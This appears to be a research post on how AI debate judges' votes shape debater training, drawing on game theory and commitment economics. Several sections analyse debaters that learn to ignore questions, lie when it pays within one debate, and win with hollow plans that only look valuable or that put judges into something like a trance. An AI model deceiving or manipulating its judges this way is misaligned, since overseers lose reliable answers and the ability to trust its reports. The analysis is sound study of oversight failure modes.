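Collman's post suggests that if rewarding non-answers would harm training, the judge could vote at random, favouring the direct answer with some probability and the more valuable non-answer otherwise. In the model, a fixed mixture of votes doesn't produce a similar mixture of answers. But Collman lets the probability depend on the context, which could work if the debaters learn to tell the contexts apart. They might learn to answer important questions directly and to volunteer information when the question is trivial. He expects a good debater to argue for volunteering information when someone asks about lunch.

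### Answers that nobody tries

When *p* = 0, the update is zero however much the judge would like an informative answer, because a judge can't vote for a fire report that neither debater makes. With *q* = 0.9, the expression above equals 0.1 when *p* is one half, but only about 0.0004 when *p* is one in a thousand, so learning starts roughly 250 times more slowly. Collman's gradual slide matters here because debaters will probably try a small clarification, which judges can reward, even though they may never try a full plan for averting catastrophe in reply to an arithmetic question.

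The same expression is also tiny when *p* is close to 1. If judges change their minds after the debaters have stopped answering questions, they will find few direct answers to vote for.

Developers can make the copies disagree more often. In a comment on abramdemski's post, the researcher Rohin Shah suggested drawing new answers whenever both copies give the same answer, or paying a bonus for variety and phasing it out as training progresses. At *p* = 0.001, developers would have to draw about 500 pairs of answers, on average, to get one pair that differed in kind, which is possible but takes a lot of computation. At *p* = 0, redrawing would never produce such a pair, though a variety bonus might still help if *p* was only very close to zero.

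*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a repeated game and avoids this difficulty by assuming that the players have an oracle. The oracle is a procedure that finds the best reply to an opponent's past play among all possible replies, so a player can discover an answer it has never tried. There are 2ⁿ possible answers of *n* bits, and exact best replies alone are not enough for efficient learning in a game that large. Adding random noise before the oracle chooses makes efficient learning possible. In the paper's small debate experiments, noise improved the outcome in some scenarios. A language model learning from its own samples has no such oracle, so it still has to produce the fire report before a judge can reward it.

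Training on verdicts changes how real models debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after models were trained to debate, without anyone supplying the correct answers during training. Training models to argue without an opponent produced no such improvement. The paper measured judges' accuracy, so we can't infer from it whether a vote for one unrequested warning leads to others.

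### When is one vote worth casting?

Suppose a judge is about to vote for the direct answer and considers switching to the informative one. Let Δ*p* be the resulting increase in *p*, and let *N* be the number of later debates. If we count one answer per debate, the switch produces Δ*p* × *N* extra informative answers, each worth B more to the judge than a direct one. Switching is therefore worthwhile if

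Δ*p* × *N* × B > *c*.

If Δ*p* = 0.00001, B = 10 and *c* = 1, the judge gains 0.0001 per later debate, so the total gain exceeds *c* only if more than 10,000 debates follow. In a pilot project with 500 debates left, the total gain is 0.05, and the judge should vote for lunch at one o'clock. With a million left, the gain is 100, and the judge should vote for the fire report.

B in this condition is the average over the later debates, not the value of today's warning. If the later debates take place in safe buildings among people who want to know when lunch is, B may be negative, in which case rewarding the fire report will do harm. This can't happen if B is always large, as Collman assumes.

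Counting one answer per debate makes sense if the trained system will answer users without a debate. A judge who reads both answers may need only one of them to be informative, so the judge gains less from a further increase when informative answers are already common. If *p* is the chance that each answer is informative, the chance that at least one is informative is 1 − (1 − *p*)². A small increase Δ*p* raises that chance by 2(1 − *p*)Δ*p*. This equals Δ*p* when *p* is 0.5 but only a fiftieth of Δ*p* when *p* is 0.99, in which case the judge in the example needs 500,000 later debates instead of 10,000.

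The condition also assumes that the increase lasts, but other judges' votes may later produce the same increase anyway. If *p* starts at 1/2 and *q* = 0.9, the copies at first give different kinds of answer in half of all debates. Nine out of ten of those debates move θ up by one step and the tenth moves it down by one, so the average debate moves θ up by 0.4 of a step. Switching one vote moves θ by two steps, as much as five average debates, and so puts training five debates ahead. Because *p* can only rise from 1/2 to 1, that lead yields at most 2.5 extra informative answers, however long training runs.

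With B = 10, those answers are worth 25, still far more than *c* = 1. But a judge who multiplied Δ*p* by ten million later debates would estimate the benefit at 1,000. If other judges favoured direct answers just as strongly, the switch would delay the disappearance of informative answers by five debates, again gaining at most 2.5 answers.

### One vote among thousands

Collman expects any competitive debate system to use a non-human judge most of the time. If that judge is a reward model trained to predict human votes, a person's vote affects the debaters only by changing that model's predictions.

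Suppose 10,000 people have voted on cases like lunch and the fire, 3,000 of them for the fire, and the reward model averages their votes. If one more person switches their vote to the fire, the model's estimate of *q* rises from 0.3 to 0.3001. Training still pushes the debaters towards direct answers, but very slightly less strongly.

The developers can use this diluted vote many times, though. If they train the debaters on a million debates and the copies give different kinds of answer in half of them, changing *q* by 0.0001 is equivalent to changing 50 verdicts. One person's influence therefore depends on how many debates the developers run for each vote they collect.

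A vote's effect also depends on how they turn the estimate into a reward. If they give the whole reward to whichever answer the model predicts most people will prefer, the switch from 3,000 votes to 3,001 changes nothing. A single vote then matters only when people are almost evenly divided. Otherwise *F*, the effect on later debates, is zero for that judge, and even a small *c* is enough reason to vote for one o'clock.

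Real reward models generalise from examples instead of simply averaging votes. Debaters also generalise, and either may do so in ways the judge didn't intend. A judge who votes for Alice wants more warnings about real dangers, but training also reinforces her tone, her arguments and her habit of interrupting. The next Alice may have learned mainly to raise alarms, whether or not the danger is real. The small model avoids this problem by treating all informative answers as the same kind of act.

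### When training ends

Once the developers stop updating the debaters, a vote can no longer change *p*, so it has no value as a training signal. But the last vote of training can affect everything the finished system tells its users. With the numbers used earlier and a million user questions to come, that vote is worth 100 to a judge who cares about those users.

The commenter who had read Collman's post as being about fully trained debaters replied that a judge who is sure training is still going on has reasons that a judge who is sure it has ended doesn't have. The commenter worried that debaters who learn their tactics in front of the first kind of judge will probably keep ignoring questions after training, even though this no longer helps them win. In the small model they certainly will, because nothing changes *p* once training ends, so if it was 0.99 on the last day, it stays at 0.99.

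Collman expects debaters to go back to answering the question because a general question-answerer with superhuman abilities must be able to cope with unfamiliar situations, including the end of training. If we asked such a system which debating tactics work best once training has stopped, it should be able to answer correctly.

This requires much more of the debaters than the burning building example, where Alice only had to win. Now she has to know that training is over, work out that the judge has lost a reason to reward her, and change her behaviour. She may be able to describe the best tactic and still not use it, particularly if training has given her a strong habit of doing something else.

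Collman's reply also reduces what the judge can gain by voting for Alice during training. If the debaters go back to direct answers when training stops, the last vote doesn't bring users a million more useful answers, and *N* should count only the remaining training debates. If they don't go back, the judge gets those later answers, but users get a system that may ignore what they ask.

The argument for rewarding useful information also depends on whether the judge believes training is still going on. The commenter noted that the argument works even if the judge believes this only because a debater persuaded them. A judge who thinks there is a one in ten chance that training is still going on should count only a tenth of the benefit, which raises the break-even point in the example from 10,000 later debates to 100,000.

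### Honest judges and shaping judges

An honest judge votes for the answer they believe best answers the question, while a shaping judge votes for whichever answer will most improve later ones. When someone asks about lunch, the honest judge picks "one o'clock" and the shaping judge may pick the answer about the fire. Telling judges to vote honestly may keep them to the question, but Abram Demski argued in *How should AI debate be judged?* that honest votes train debaters badly even when the judge wants only a correct answer.

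He used the example of adding up a long list of numbers, with a judge who can add only two at a time. One debater claims that the total is 92. The other says that it is 91, because the first half of the list comes to 50 and the second half to 41. Debaters are supposed to learn to split the problem like this. The judge can check that 50 + 41 = 91, but early in training has no reason to trust either half total. An honest judge may therefore be no more likely to vote for the debater who splits the list than for the one who merely states a total. In that case, if we treat splitting as the informative answer in the small model, *q* is close to 1/2 and training barely favors either strategy.

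Catching the other side in a lie does not help much either. A debater who shows that the opponent got a half total wrong may also have the wrong total, so an honest judge needs evidence that this debater is right before voting for them.

Demski expected the signal to fail again late in training. He assumed that one debater answers first and can take the best answer, which leaves the other to defend a worse one. A judge who knows this will believe the first debater and dismiss the second's criticism as probable lies. The first debater could then stop justifying its claims and still win. Demski allowed that an honest judge with moderate trust might avoid both failures, but he wanted an argument that it would.

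In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy preferred to keep the judge honest and get the missing information elsewhere, for example by first training the system on debates between people. She had also been imagining yes-or-no questions where each debater is assigned a side, so that the judge couldn't tell in advance who was right. Demski agreed that this greatly reduced his concerns, though the original proposal let debaters choose their own answers.

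Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, answered that what a judge should infer depends on how much time is left. With none left, the judge makes a best guess. If time remains and nobody challenges a statement, the judge should assume that the debater could have defended it in a debate one step shorter. So if the debater who said 92 doesn't challenge the 50 or the 41, the judge accepts both, and 91 wins. If that debater does challenge the 41, the remaining time goes to that dispute. Under the rules OpenAI was using at the end of 2019, the judge then decided only that dispute and ignored the disagreement about the total.

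Christiano conceded that this assumption is false at the beginning of training. Even at the end, silence shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a longer argument. But he thought the assumption would start training in the right direction, because a debater who justified a claim would beat one who didn't. False justifications might succeed until opponents learned to challenge them. He also expected the two kinds of judge to converge. If debate works, the better answer wins at equilibrium, and a judge who trusts debate will honestly believe that answer is better.

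They would come to agree on which answer is correct, but they could still disagree about the fire. Both may accept that one o'clock is the best time for lunch and disagree only about whether the debater who said so should win. Under Christiano's rule, the judge settles this by making an assumption about unchallenged statements, not by weighing up the future. This improves the debaters' arguments without encouraging judges to reward whatever they would like to hear more of.

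In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski later described another way to reward good arguments. After each turn, the judge assesses the new argument as if nobody will defeat it. If it seems to be a decisive reply to the previous argument, the debater who made it gets one point and the opponent loses two. A debater whose reply wins a point but is then defeated ends up one point down, while conceding loses no points, so debaters have reason to make only the replies they can defend. Alice's fire report could score well under this rule, because it is a decisive reply to "one o'clock" if the building will have burned down by then. But a valuable plan for averting catastrophe would not earn a point as a reply to "2 + 2 is 4", because it doesn't defeat that claim.

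## Can a judge's promise or reputation draw out useful answers?

Debaters that learn by gradient descent adjust to votes the judge has already cast. More capable debaters may also predict the next vote and choose their answers to suit it. The vote Bob expects can then affect his answer, because he will offer his plan only if he expects it to win.

In the simplest case, Alice always answers "4" and only Bob can offer the plan instead. If Bob also answers "4", he wins half the time. If he offers the plan, he wins with probability *v*, the chance that the judge votes for it, so he offers it only if he expects *v* to be above 1/2. If two direct answers are worth 0 to the judge, a plan is worth B, and voting for it over "4" reduces the judge's payoff by *c*. With B = 10 and *c* = 1, a judge who gets the plan and votes for it receives 9.

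Once the judge has read the plan, though, voting for "4" gives the judge 10, which is 1 more than voting for the plan. Bob can predict this, so he answers "4" himself, and the judge gets 0 instead of 9.

### Why the judge would break the promise

Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted on it. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) call a policy consistent if each decision is the best one available, given what people have already done and that policymakers will make later decisions the same way. They show that a consistent policy can be worse than a fixed rule, even when everyone agrees on the goal.

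One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If people believed the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know the government will want to protect the houses once they are built, so they build them and the government builds the dams. Another example is patents. Once an inventor has produced something new, the efficient policy is to refuse the patent and let everyone use the invention, but a government known to do this would get fewer inventions. The judge's vote would reward Bob's plan as a patent rewards an invention.

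If *x* is the probability that Bob offers the plan, the judge's expected payoff is

*x*(B − *cv*).

After Bob has answered, *x* is fixed and the payoff falls as *v* rises, so the judge sets *v* to 0. Before he answers, *x* depends on the *v* he expects. It is 0 if he expects *v* to be below 1/2 and 1 if he expects it to be above, so the judge would like to fix *v* in advance just above 1/2 and get a payoff of almost 9.5. Kydland and Prescott make the same point with calculus. A consistent policy leaves out the effect of a later decision on what people did earlier, so it is optimal only if there is no such effect or the effect makes no difference to the goal.

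The judge therefore loses least by promising to vote for the plan slightly more than half the time, but Bob would find it hard to check whether the judge keeps that promise. Over three debates, a judge who keeps a 51% promise has about a 12% chance of voting for "4" every time. A judge who promises always to vote for the plan loses about 0.5 more per debate, but a single vote for "4" reveals a breach.

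Kydland and Prescott's policymaker takes the whole future into account and still chooses badly, because the benefit of the decision came through what people expected, and they have already acted. The judge in a one-shot debate can likewise weigh every consequence of the vote correctly and still choose "4", so the problem is not short-sightedness. Bob only has to predict whether the plan's chance of winning is above one half, which doesn't require perfect foresight.

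In a one-shot debate, voting for the plan is never the judge's best choice by the time of the vote, and Bob knows this. A promise to vote for the plan could therefore have a point, even though the judge is already free to vote for it whenever that is best. The economist Stanley Fischer wrote in 1988 that the case for binding monetary rules had seemed weak until 1977 because of a similar freedom, since a policymaker with discretion could always adopt whatever policy was desirable.

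### The comparison with Newcomb's problem

The commenter drocta, who asked why a judge would pick the more useful answer, saw a resemblance to a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to act when someone has already predicted what you will do. In the version in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a demon places people in front of two transparent boxes, and the left one contains a thousand dollars. In the standard set-up, the right one contains a million if the demon predicted that the person would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Someone who sees both boxes full can take only the right one ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Taking both adds a thousand dollars, and the demon can't remove the million. But if the demon predicts well, people who would take both hardly ever see the million.

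In drocta's version, the million-dollar box is missing if the demon expects the person to take both, and the other box holds only a trivial reward. One-boxing corresponds to voting for the very useful answer that ignores the question, and two-boxing to voting for the answer that seems correct while still using whatever is useful in both answers. In the notation used here, the million is B and the trivial reward is the *c* that the judge saves by following the instruction.

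The comparison fits a one-shot debate well. Before the judge votes, Bob predicts the vote and uses that prediction to decide whether to fill the box. The vote can't empty the box afterward. Bob's predictions can be much less reliable than the demon's. Suppose he predicts the judge correctly with probability *r*. A judge disposed to reward the plan expects 9*r*, and one disposed to vote for "4" expects 10(1 − *r*), so the first judge does better if *r* is above 10/19, or about 53%.

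A judge may benefit from being the sort of person who rewards plans and still have no reason to vote for this one. *On Functional Decision Theory* also describes similar cases, in which people would be better off if they were irrational. In one, a prisoner and her clone each get five years because both rationally confess, when they would have got one year each by irrationally staying silent.

Making the boxes transparent weakens the case for one-boxing. When the right box is closed, some decision theorists recommend taking only that box because doing so is good evidence that it contains the million. The debate judge has already read the plan, so a vote for Bob can't be evidence that it exists. A judge who considers only what the vote will cause also has no reason to choose Bob if there are no later debates. To justify voting for Bob in that case, the judge would need a theory such as functional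 or updateless decision theory, which assesses a whole policy, including what it leads predictors to do. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, Collman suggests that even a judge who follows rules on principle might reconsider after understanding updateless decision theory.

This led drocta to suggest that developers who want correct answers could choose a judge who doesn't think of an act as a choice of what kind of agent to be, or who doesn't see why one-boxing makes sense. The judge wouldn't need unshakeable principles. Such a judge would simply vote for "4", and debaters who predicted this would answer the question.

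The comparison fits less well in two other respects. The demon has nothing to gain by rewarding one-boxers, whereas Bob offers the plan because he wants to win. The demon also doesn't try to influence people's choices, but Alice and Bob try to persuade the judge until the vote, so Bob has to predict how the judge will respond to their arguments.

Bob may also be predicting how people in general vote rather than how this judge will. If nine judges in ten would vote for the fire report over "one o'clock", he may report the fire to all ten. The tenth can then vote for "one o'clock" and still have learned about the fire. Newcomb's demon would prevent this by predicting that judge's own vote. A judge's own disposition affects Bob's answer only if Bob knows something about that judge.

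Debates also usually come in series. Collman replied to drocta that the judge needs no "complex/exotic decision-theoretic reasoning" to vote for the fire report, because the vote will affect later answers. Similarly, someone who faced the same demon every morning would have an ordinary reason to leave the thousand dollars behind if the demon based each prediction on their earlier choices.

### Can the judge be held to a promise?

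Commitment is the judge's ability to fix a voting rule in advance and be held to it after reading the answers. Collman says people can't make binding commitments of this kind, and that "saying words doesn't qualify". He was talking about a promise to stick to the question, but a promise to reward Bob's plan has the same problem.

Collman also doubts that oversight would make a judge stick to the question, because debaters would look for exceptions that persuaded the overseers as well as the judge. An overseer might have more success enforcing the opposite promise. If the operator fined the judge 2 for voting against a valuable plan, the judge would get 9 for voting for Bob and 8 for voting for "4". But an operator who wants such plans can change the instruction, which removes *c* and the judge's reason to break the promise. The difficulty arises mainly when the judge wants informative answers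 and the operator has asked for direct ones.

A judge model with frozen parameters can't change its rule after reading an answer. The fixed digit classifier that Irving and colleagues used was fully committed in this sense. Developers who freeze a model trained on human verdicts commit to its voting rule until they update the model, though they may not know exactly what that rule is.

### When a promise adds nothing

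*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) describes a class of situations in which a decision-maker, the principal, does just as well without commitment. An agent has some verifiable evidence and chooses how much to reveal, and the principal then chooses the agent's reward. The agent always wants a larger reward, while the principal wants the reward to be as close as possible to what the agent deserves.

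In their example, a professor negotiates a salary with a dean, who wants to pay what the professor is worth. Half of professors have no evidence about their worth and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Professors with good news reveal it and get 90. Those with bad news hide it, so the dean can't distinguish them from professors with no evidence and pays both groups their combined average of 50.

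Announcing a salary scale in advance wouldn't help the dean. To get professors to reveal bad news, the dean would have to pay at least as much for bad news as for no news, even though the professors with bad news are worth less. The best scale is therefore still 90 for good news and 50 for everyone else. Hart and colleagues prove a general version of this result for equilibria in which the agent tells the whole truth whenever hiding part of it would bring no extra reward.

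Debate breaks their assumption that the message itself doesn't affect anyone's payoff. A rejection letter benefits a dean only by showing what salary to pay, while the judge gets B from reading the plan. The dean also still wants to pay 90 to a professor worth 90 after seeing the evidence, but the judge in a one-shot debate has no such reason to reward Bob after reading the plan. An honest judge deciding which answer is correct is more like the dean, because this judge also wants the reward to match the facts.

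The result also depends on what the agent wants. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), an earlier version of the paper, includes a variant with two equally common kinds of professor. One has no evidence and a value of 60, and the other has bad news and a value of 30. The professor with bad news wants a salary as close as possible to 50, because too high a salary would bring unwanted duties. If the dean can't commit to salaries in advance, this professor hides the news and both kinds get 45. If the dean commits to paying 30 for bad news and 71 for no news, the professor reveals the bad news, because 30 is closer to 50 than 71 is. With the dean's loss measured as the squared difference between salary and value, commitment reduces the average loss from 225 to 60.5. But after hearing no news, the dean would rather pay 60 than 71, and a professor with bad news who expected that would hide it again.

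Commitment also becomes useful when evidence is costly for the agent to produce. *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment* (Preusser, 2022) models an agent who wants a principal to accept a proposal and can influence its quality at a cost. If the principal can't commit, the agent aims for a quality just high enough for acceptance, and the principal is typically no better off than if they had decided without consulting the agent. A principal who can commit does better by setting a higher standard and rejecting some proposals that would be worth accepting. The principal may also accept some poor proposals to compensate the agent for the cost. Preusser gives the example of a court judge whose reputation for being tough on prosecutors is valuable because it affects what evidence they gather.

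Bob too loses something by offering a plan, because he gives up the even chance of winning he would have had with "4". The judge's promise makes up for that loss. The promise may not also need to set a high standard, because if Alice has useful things to say as well, Bob has to offer something better than she does.

### How a reputation can replace a promise

A judge who can't be held to a promise may still keep it to protect a reputation, which is what debaters expect of the judge's next vote given the earlier ones. Suppose the same judge hears one debate after another. Bob offers a plan each time until he sees the judge vote for "4" instead, and then gives only direct answers. The discount factor δ is how much the judge values a benefit in the next debate relative to the same benefit now. For a patient judge, δ is the chance that another debate will follow, so if δ = 0.9, the judge can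 expect nine more debates on average.

A judge who always votes for the plan gets B − *c* each time, for a total value of

(B − *c*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (B − *c*)/(1 − δ).

A judge who votes for "4" gets B now and nothing afterwards. Rewarding the plan is therefore at least as good if

(B − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ B.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives B − *c* ≥ B − δB, which simplifies to

*c* ≤ δB.

With B = 10 and *c* = 1, this holds whenever δ is at least 0.1. If δ = 0.9, keeping the reputation is worth 90 and giving it up is worth 10. In an earlier example with the same B and *c*, votes worked only through gradient descent. Each vote barely changed the debaters, so the judge needed more than 10,000 later debates. Here, a one-in-ten chance of another debate is enough, because a single vote changes Bob's behaviour completely.

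Bob stops offering plans because he now expects "4" to beat a plan, so he has an even chance of winning with a direct answer and no chance with a plan. The judge no longer has a reputation to protect, so they have no reason to incur *c*.

Bob may not always notice when the judge breaks the promise. If he notices with probability *m*, voting for "4" saves the judge *c* now but carries a probability *m* of losing all later plans, which are worth δ(B − *c*)/(1 − δ) to a judge who goes on rewarding them. The judge keeps the promise if *c* ≤ *m*δ(B − *c*)/(1 − δ), or

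*m*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *c*/(B − *c*).

When *m* = 1, this reduces to the earlier condition. The right-hand side is 1/9 in the example, and δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of later debates for a patient judge.

| Chance that Bob notices | Smallest δ that works | Expected later debates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.991 | 111 |

If Bob catches only one breach in a hundred, eleven more debates are still enough. So few are needed because a plan is worth ten times what the judge gives up to reward one. If *c* were 9 instead of 1, the right-hand side would be 9, and the judge would need 900 more debates at the same detection rate.

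Bob could also respond to a broken promise by giving a direct answer in the next debate only, then going back to offering plans. Breaking the promise would then save the judge *c* now and lose δ(B − *c*), so the judge keeps the promise if δ is at least 1/9. Forgiving the judge barely weakens the incentive to keep the promise in this case, and it prevents a single misread vote from making Bob stop offering plans for good.

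If Alice can offer plans too, the reputation becomes slightly easier to sustain. When both debaters ignore the question, the judge can't follow the instruction, so neither vote brings the extra loss *c*. The judge loses *c* only if one of them tries a direct answer and the judge votes for the plan instead, and that vote preserves later plans worth δB/(1 − δ). This is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/11. But the debaters then rarely see the judge choose between a plan and a direct answer, so they have little evidence of how the judge would vote.

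### When everyone expects direct answers

The same judge and debaters can also reach an equilibrium in which the debaters give only direct answers. If Bob expects the judge to vote for "4", he answers "4". If he offered a plan instead, and the judge expected one vote to make no difference to his later answers, the judge would vote for "4" to avoid *c*. Bob's expectation is therefore correct, and neither he nor the judge can gain by changing strategy alone. This holds however patient the judge is, even if δ = 0.99 and the judge would gladly accept *c* in return for getting plans regularly.

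The judge can't build a reputation for rewarding plans, because Bob never offers one. Bob can't learn how the judge would treat a plan from votes between two direct answers.

Here a promise could help even though nobody can enforce it. If the judge says "I will vote for the most valuable information" and Bob starts offering plans, the judge has good reason to keep rewarding them as long as δ is at least 0.1. Bob can learn from the promise which of two possible patterns to expect, but he learns little about what kind of judge he faces, since any judge who wants plans would say the same thing. Even a judge who knew that this was their last debate would say it, and then vote for "4".

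### If everyone knows when the debates will end

Suppose everyone knows that there will be exactly 100 debates. In the last one, the judge no longer benefits from a reputation and will vote for "4", so Bob answers directly. The judge's vote in the 99th debate therefore can't affect what Bob does in the 100th, so the judge has no reason to reward a plan then either. The same reasoning applies to the 98th debate, and so on back to the first. Bob never offers a plan, even though the judge could have gained nearly 900 from 100 plans.

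Economists knew this argument from the chain-store paradox, which Reinhard Selten described in 1978. A chain with shops in 20 towns faces a possible competitor in each town in turn. It could start a price war against the first competitor to frighten off the rest. But in the last town it has no one left to frighten off, so it has no reason to fight there, and by the same backward reasoning it has no reason to fight in any of the others.

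Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, showed that a little doubt can change this result. If competitors think there is even a small chance that the chain is a firm that always fights, an ordinary chain will fight early on to maintain that belief. The argument requires competitors to have this doubt, to see how the chain treated earlier competitors, and to face the same chain each time.

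In AI debate, Bob would be unsure whether the judge always rewards plans. Let μ be the probability he assigns to this. In the last debate, an ordinary judge votes for "4", so Bob offers a plan only if μ is at least 1/2.

With two debates left, an ordinary judge may reward a plan to get another one, giving up 1 now to gain up to 10 next time. But if μ is below 1/2 and every ordinary judge did this, Bob would learn nothing from the vote and still wouldn't offer a plan in the last debate. In equilibrium, an ordinary judge therefore rewards the plan only some of the time, at the rate where a reward raises Bob's estimate to exactly 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the estimate after a reward is μ divided by the total probability of a reward, so that probability must be 2μ. Bob offers a plan in the first of the two debates if 2μ is at least 1/2, or μ is at least 1/4.

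Each additional debate halves the estimate Bob needs, so with *n* debates left it is (1/2)ⁿ. If Bob initially gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that the judge always rewards plans, that is enough with ten debates left, because (1/2)¹⁰ is about 0.00098. In a series of 100 debates with a patient judge, Bob would never offer a plan if he were sure the judge didn't always reward them. Given that small chance, he offers plans for about the first 90 debates, and then the arrangement starts to break down.

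*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) gives a more general result for a patient player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom cares only about the current round. If the opponents see the player's past actions and give some probability to the player always taking a particular action, the player can get almost as much in any Nash equilibrium as by publicly committing to that action. Debaters who are rewarded only for the current debate are like these opponents, even if the same two systems take part every time.

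This is because Bob learns quickly when the judge's vote surprises him. If he thinks a plan has less than an even chance of getting the judge's vote and the judge votes for it, his estimate that the judge always rewards plans at least doubles. Starting from one in a thousand, his estimate passes 1/2 after at most nine such votes. Nine votes reduce the judge's payoff by 9, which is less than the value of a single plan.

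But a debater who answers "4" doesn't find out how the judge would have treated a plan, whereas a competitor who enters a town does find out whether the chain fights. The judge can create these surprises only if Bob sometimes offers a plan even though he expects it to lose. If chance variation leads him to do so once in 100 debates, nine surprises take about 900 debates. If he never does so, the equilibrium with only direct answers can last indefinitely.

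A judge can only build a reputation that the debaters consider possible. If Bob thinks the judge may be honest, but rules out a judge who always rewards plans, then a vote for "4" strengthens the judge's reputation for honesty. An operator who wants direct answers would welcome this. A reputation for rewarding useful information can do harm if it also attracts answers that only sound useful.

### Hidden votes, changing judges and missing records

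If the debaters never see how the judge voted, *m* is zero. The left-hand side of the condition is then zero too, so a judge with any positive *c* votes for "4" however many debates follow. Even if Bob sees every vote, *m* can be low, because when the judge votes against him he may not be able to tell whether the plan was bad, Alice found a mistake in it, or the judge broke a promise.

Changing judges can also remove the incentive. Suppose an operator picks one of 100 judges at random for each debate, and δ = 0.9. On average, nine more debates follow, so each judge can expect to hear only 0.09 more debates. If Bob can't tell the judges apart, one judge's vote for "4" leads him to stop giving any of them plans. A judge who cares only about their own debates loses 0.09 × 9 = 0.81, which is less than the 1 saved by voting for "4", so each judge would rather let the others maintain the group's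 reputation.

Collman's judges care about the world, so they would count the loss in all nine later debates, which is 81, and vote for the plan. But if Bob keeps a separate record for each judge, a vote for "4" affects only the later debates that the same judge hears, an expected 0.09 debates. Even such a judge then has only 0.81 at stake and should vote for "4" to save the 1. So when judges care about everyone's debates, a shared reputation works better than individual ones, unless the group is so varied that Bob ignores any single vote.

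The debaters also have to know how the judge has voted before. Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game, but mention that debaters could use information from past debates to make better decisions. A language model with frozen parameters can't do this unless someone gives it the earlier votes, for example in its prompt. Without them, it has to rely on what it already knows about people in general. It may correctly predict that most people would rather hear about a fire than about lunch, and report the fire for that reason. But this judge's vote can't change that prediction, so the judge has no reputation to protect.

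### Does repetition change optimal play?

Irving and colleagues argue that letting debaters use information from past debates doesn't change optimal play, because the game is zero-sum. In their view, a debater who treats each debate separately can do at least as well as in any equilibrium of the repeated game.

This is right if the judge's voting rule stays the same. Suppose Alice has a strategy that guarantees her at least an even chance of winning any single debate. If she uses it every time, she can expect to win at least half of 100 debates. Bob can do the same, so neither can expect to win more than half against an opponent who plays well. In other repeated games, players can reward each other for cooperating, as two shops do when they both keep prices high. Alice and Bob have nothing to gain from such an arrangement because their game is zero-sum.

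However, the argument assumes that the judge's votes don't depend on what happened in earlier debates. Suppose the judge rewards plans for the first 50 debates, then votes for "4" over a plan and prefers direct answers from then on. Bob should now stop offering plans. If he ignored the record and kept offering them, he would lose every later debate to Alice's "4".

The game between Alice and Bob is still zero-sum after the judge changes, and each of them can still play well by giving the best answer to the judge's current rule, using the record only to find out what that rule is. Irving and colleagues are therefore still right that the debaters don't need long-term plans or deals with each other, but repetition has changed which answer is optimal.

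Sometimes a debater does need to think about later debates. Suppose the judge becomes suspicious of any debater caught lying. A lie might raise Bob's chance of winning today from 50% to 60% but lower his chance in each of the next five debates from 50% to 40%. On average, he would gain 0.1 wins today and lose 0.5 wins later. He should lie if he cares only about today's debate, but he does better over all six by telling the truth.

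The claim about repetition also concerns only the debaters' payoffs, since the judge's payoff isn't part of the zero-sum game. When Bob stops offering plans and both debaters answer "4", each still wins half the time, as they did when both offered plans. The judge loses B in every debate, but the debaters together lose nothing, so they have no shared reason to go back to offering plans.

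## What if the judge cannot tell useful information from persuasive claims?

So far, we have assumed that the judge knows B, the real value of an informative answer. But real judges vote on how valuable an answer seems after the debaters have argued about it. If Bob can make a plan with no real value look as good as a valuable one, the judge will reward both.

A commenter under *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* doubted that optimal debaters would offer real plans, and thought they might instead put the judge into something closer to a trance. The commenter would be surprised to see even an answer that looked like a plan, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine with a detailed physics argument and one division of zero by zero hidden in the proof, and more surprised to see a plan that worked.

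A judge who accepts answers that ignore the question makes hollow plans more likely to win, though Collman's argument doesn't depend on hollow plans. Suppose that in 100 debates, the debaters know something worth interrupting for in only ten. Alice offers a plan in those ten and answers directly in the other 90. Bob offers a plan every time, even if it has to be a hollow one. The judges prefer a plan to a direct answer nine times in ten and can't tell a hollow plan from a real one. Alice wins five of the ten debates where both offer real plans and nine of the other 90, so Bob wins 86 out of 100. Training then pushes both debaters toward offering plans even when they have nothing real to propose.

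Suppose acting on a real plan gains the judge 10 and acting on a hollow one loses 2. If 10 of Bob's 100 plans are real and the judge acts on all of them, the judge gains 100 and loses 180. That net loss of 80 is worse than getting 100 direct answers with no extra value. The case for rewarding useful information assumed that voting for useful answers would lead to more of them, but this judge's votes lead to more answers that only seem useful. The effect of a vote on later debates, *F*, can therefore be negative even when the judge expects it to be large and positive.

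Alice can try to expose Bob's invented plans. If she succeeds with probability *e*, and an exposed plan always loses, Bob wins with an invented plan 0.9(1 − *e*) of the time. Answering directly would give him a 50% chance of winning, so inventing a plan is the better strategy for him unless she exposes more than 44% of them.

### A larger set of false answers

A question limits the lies a debater can tell. When someone asks what time the library opens, a false answer has to be a wrong time. Developers can use this limit by choosing questions carefully. Collman suggests that there may be a narrow class of questions where honest answers reliably win or a false answer would do little harm. This protection largely disappears if debaters can win with an off-topic answer.

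Suppose each false claim has a one-in-a-thousand chance of convincing the judge and surviving the opponent's reply. If the chances are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of 100 false claims about the library would succeed. With 10,000 false claims on any subject, the chance is 99.995%. A debater needs only one such claim and can search for it. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a judge who understands plumbing will see through many false claims about plumbing. But a debater who can change the subject will choose one the judge understands less well.

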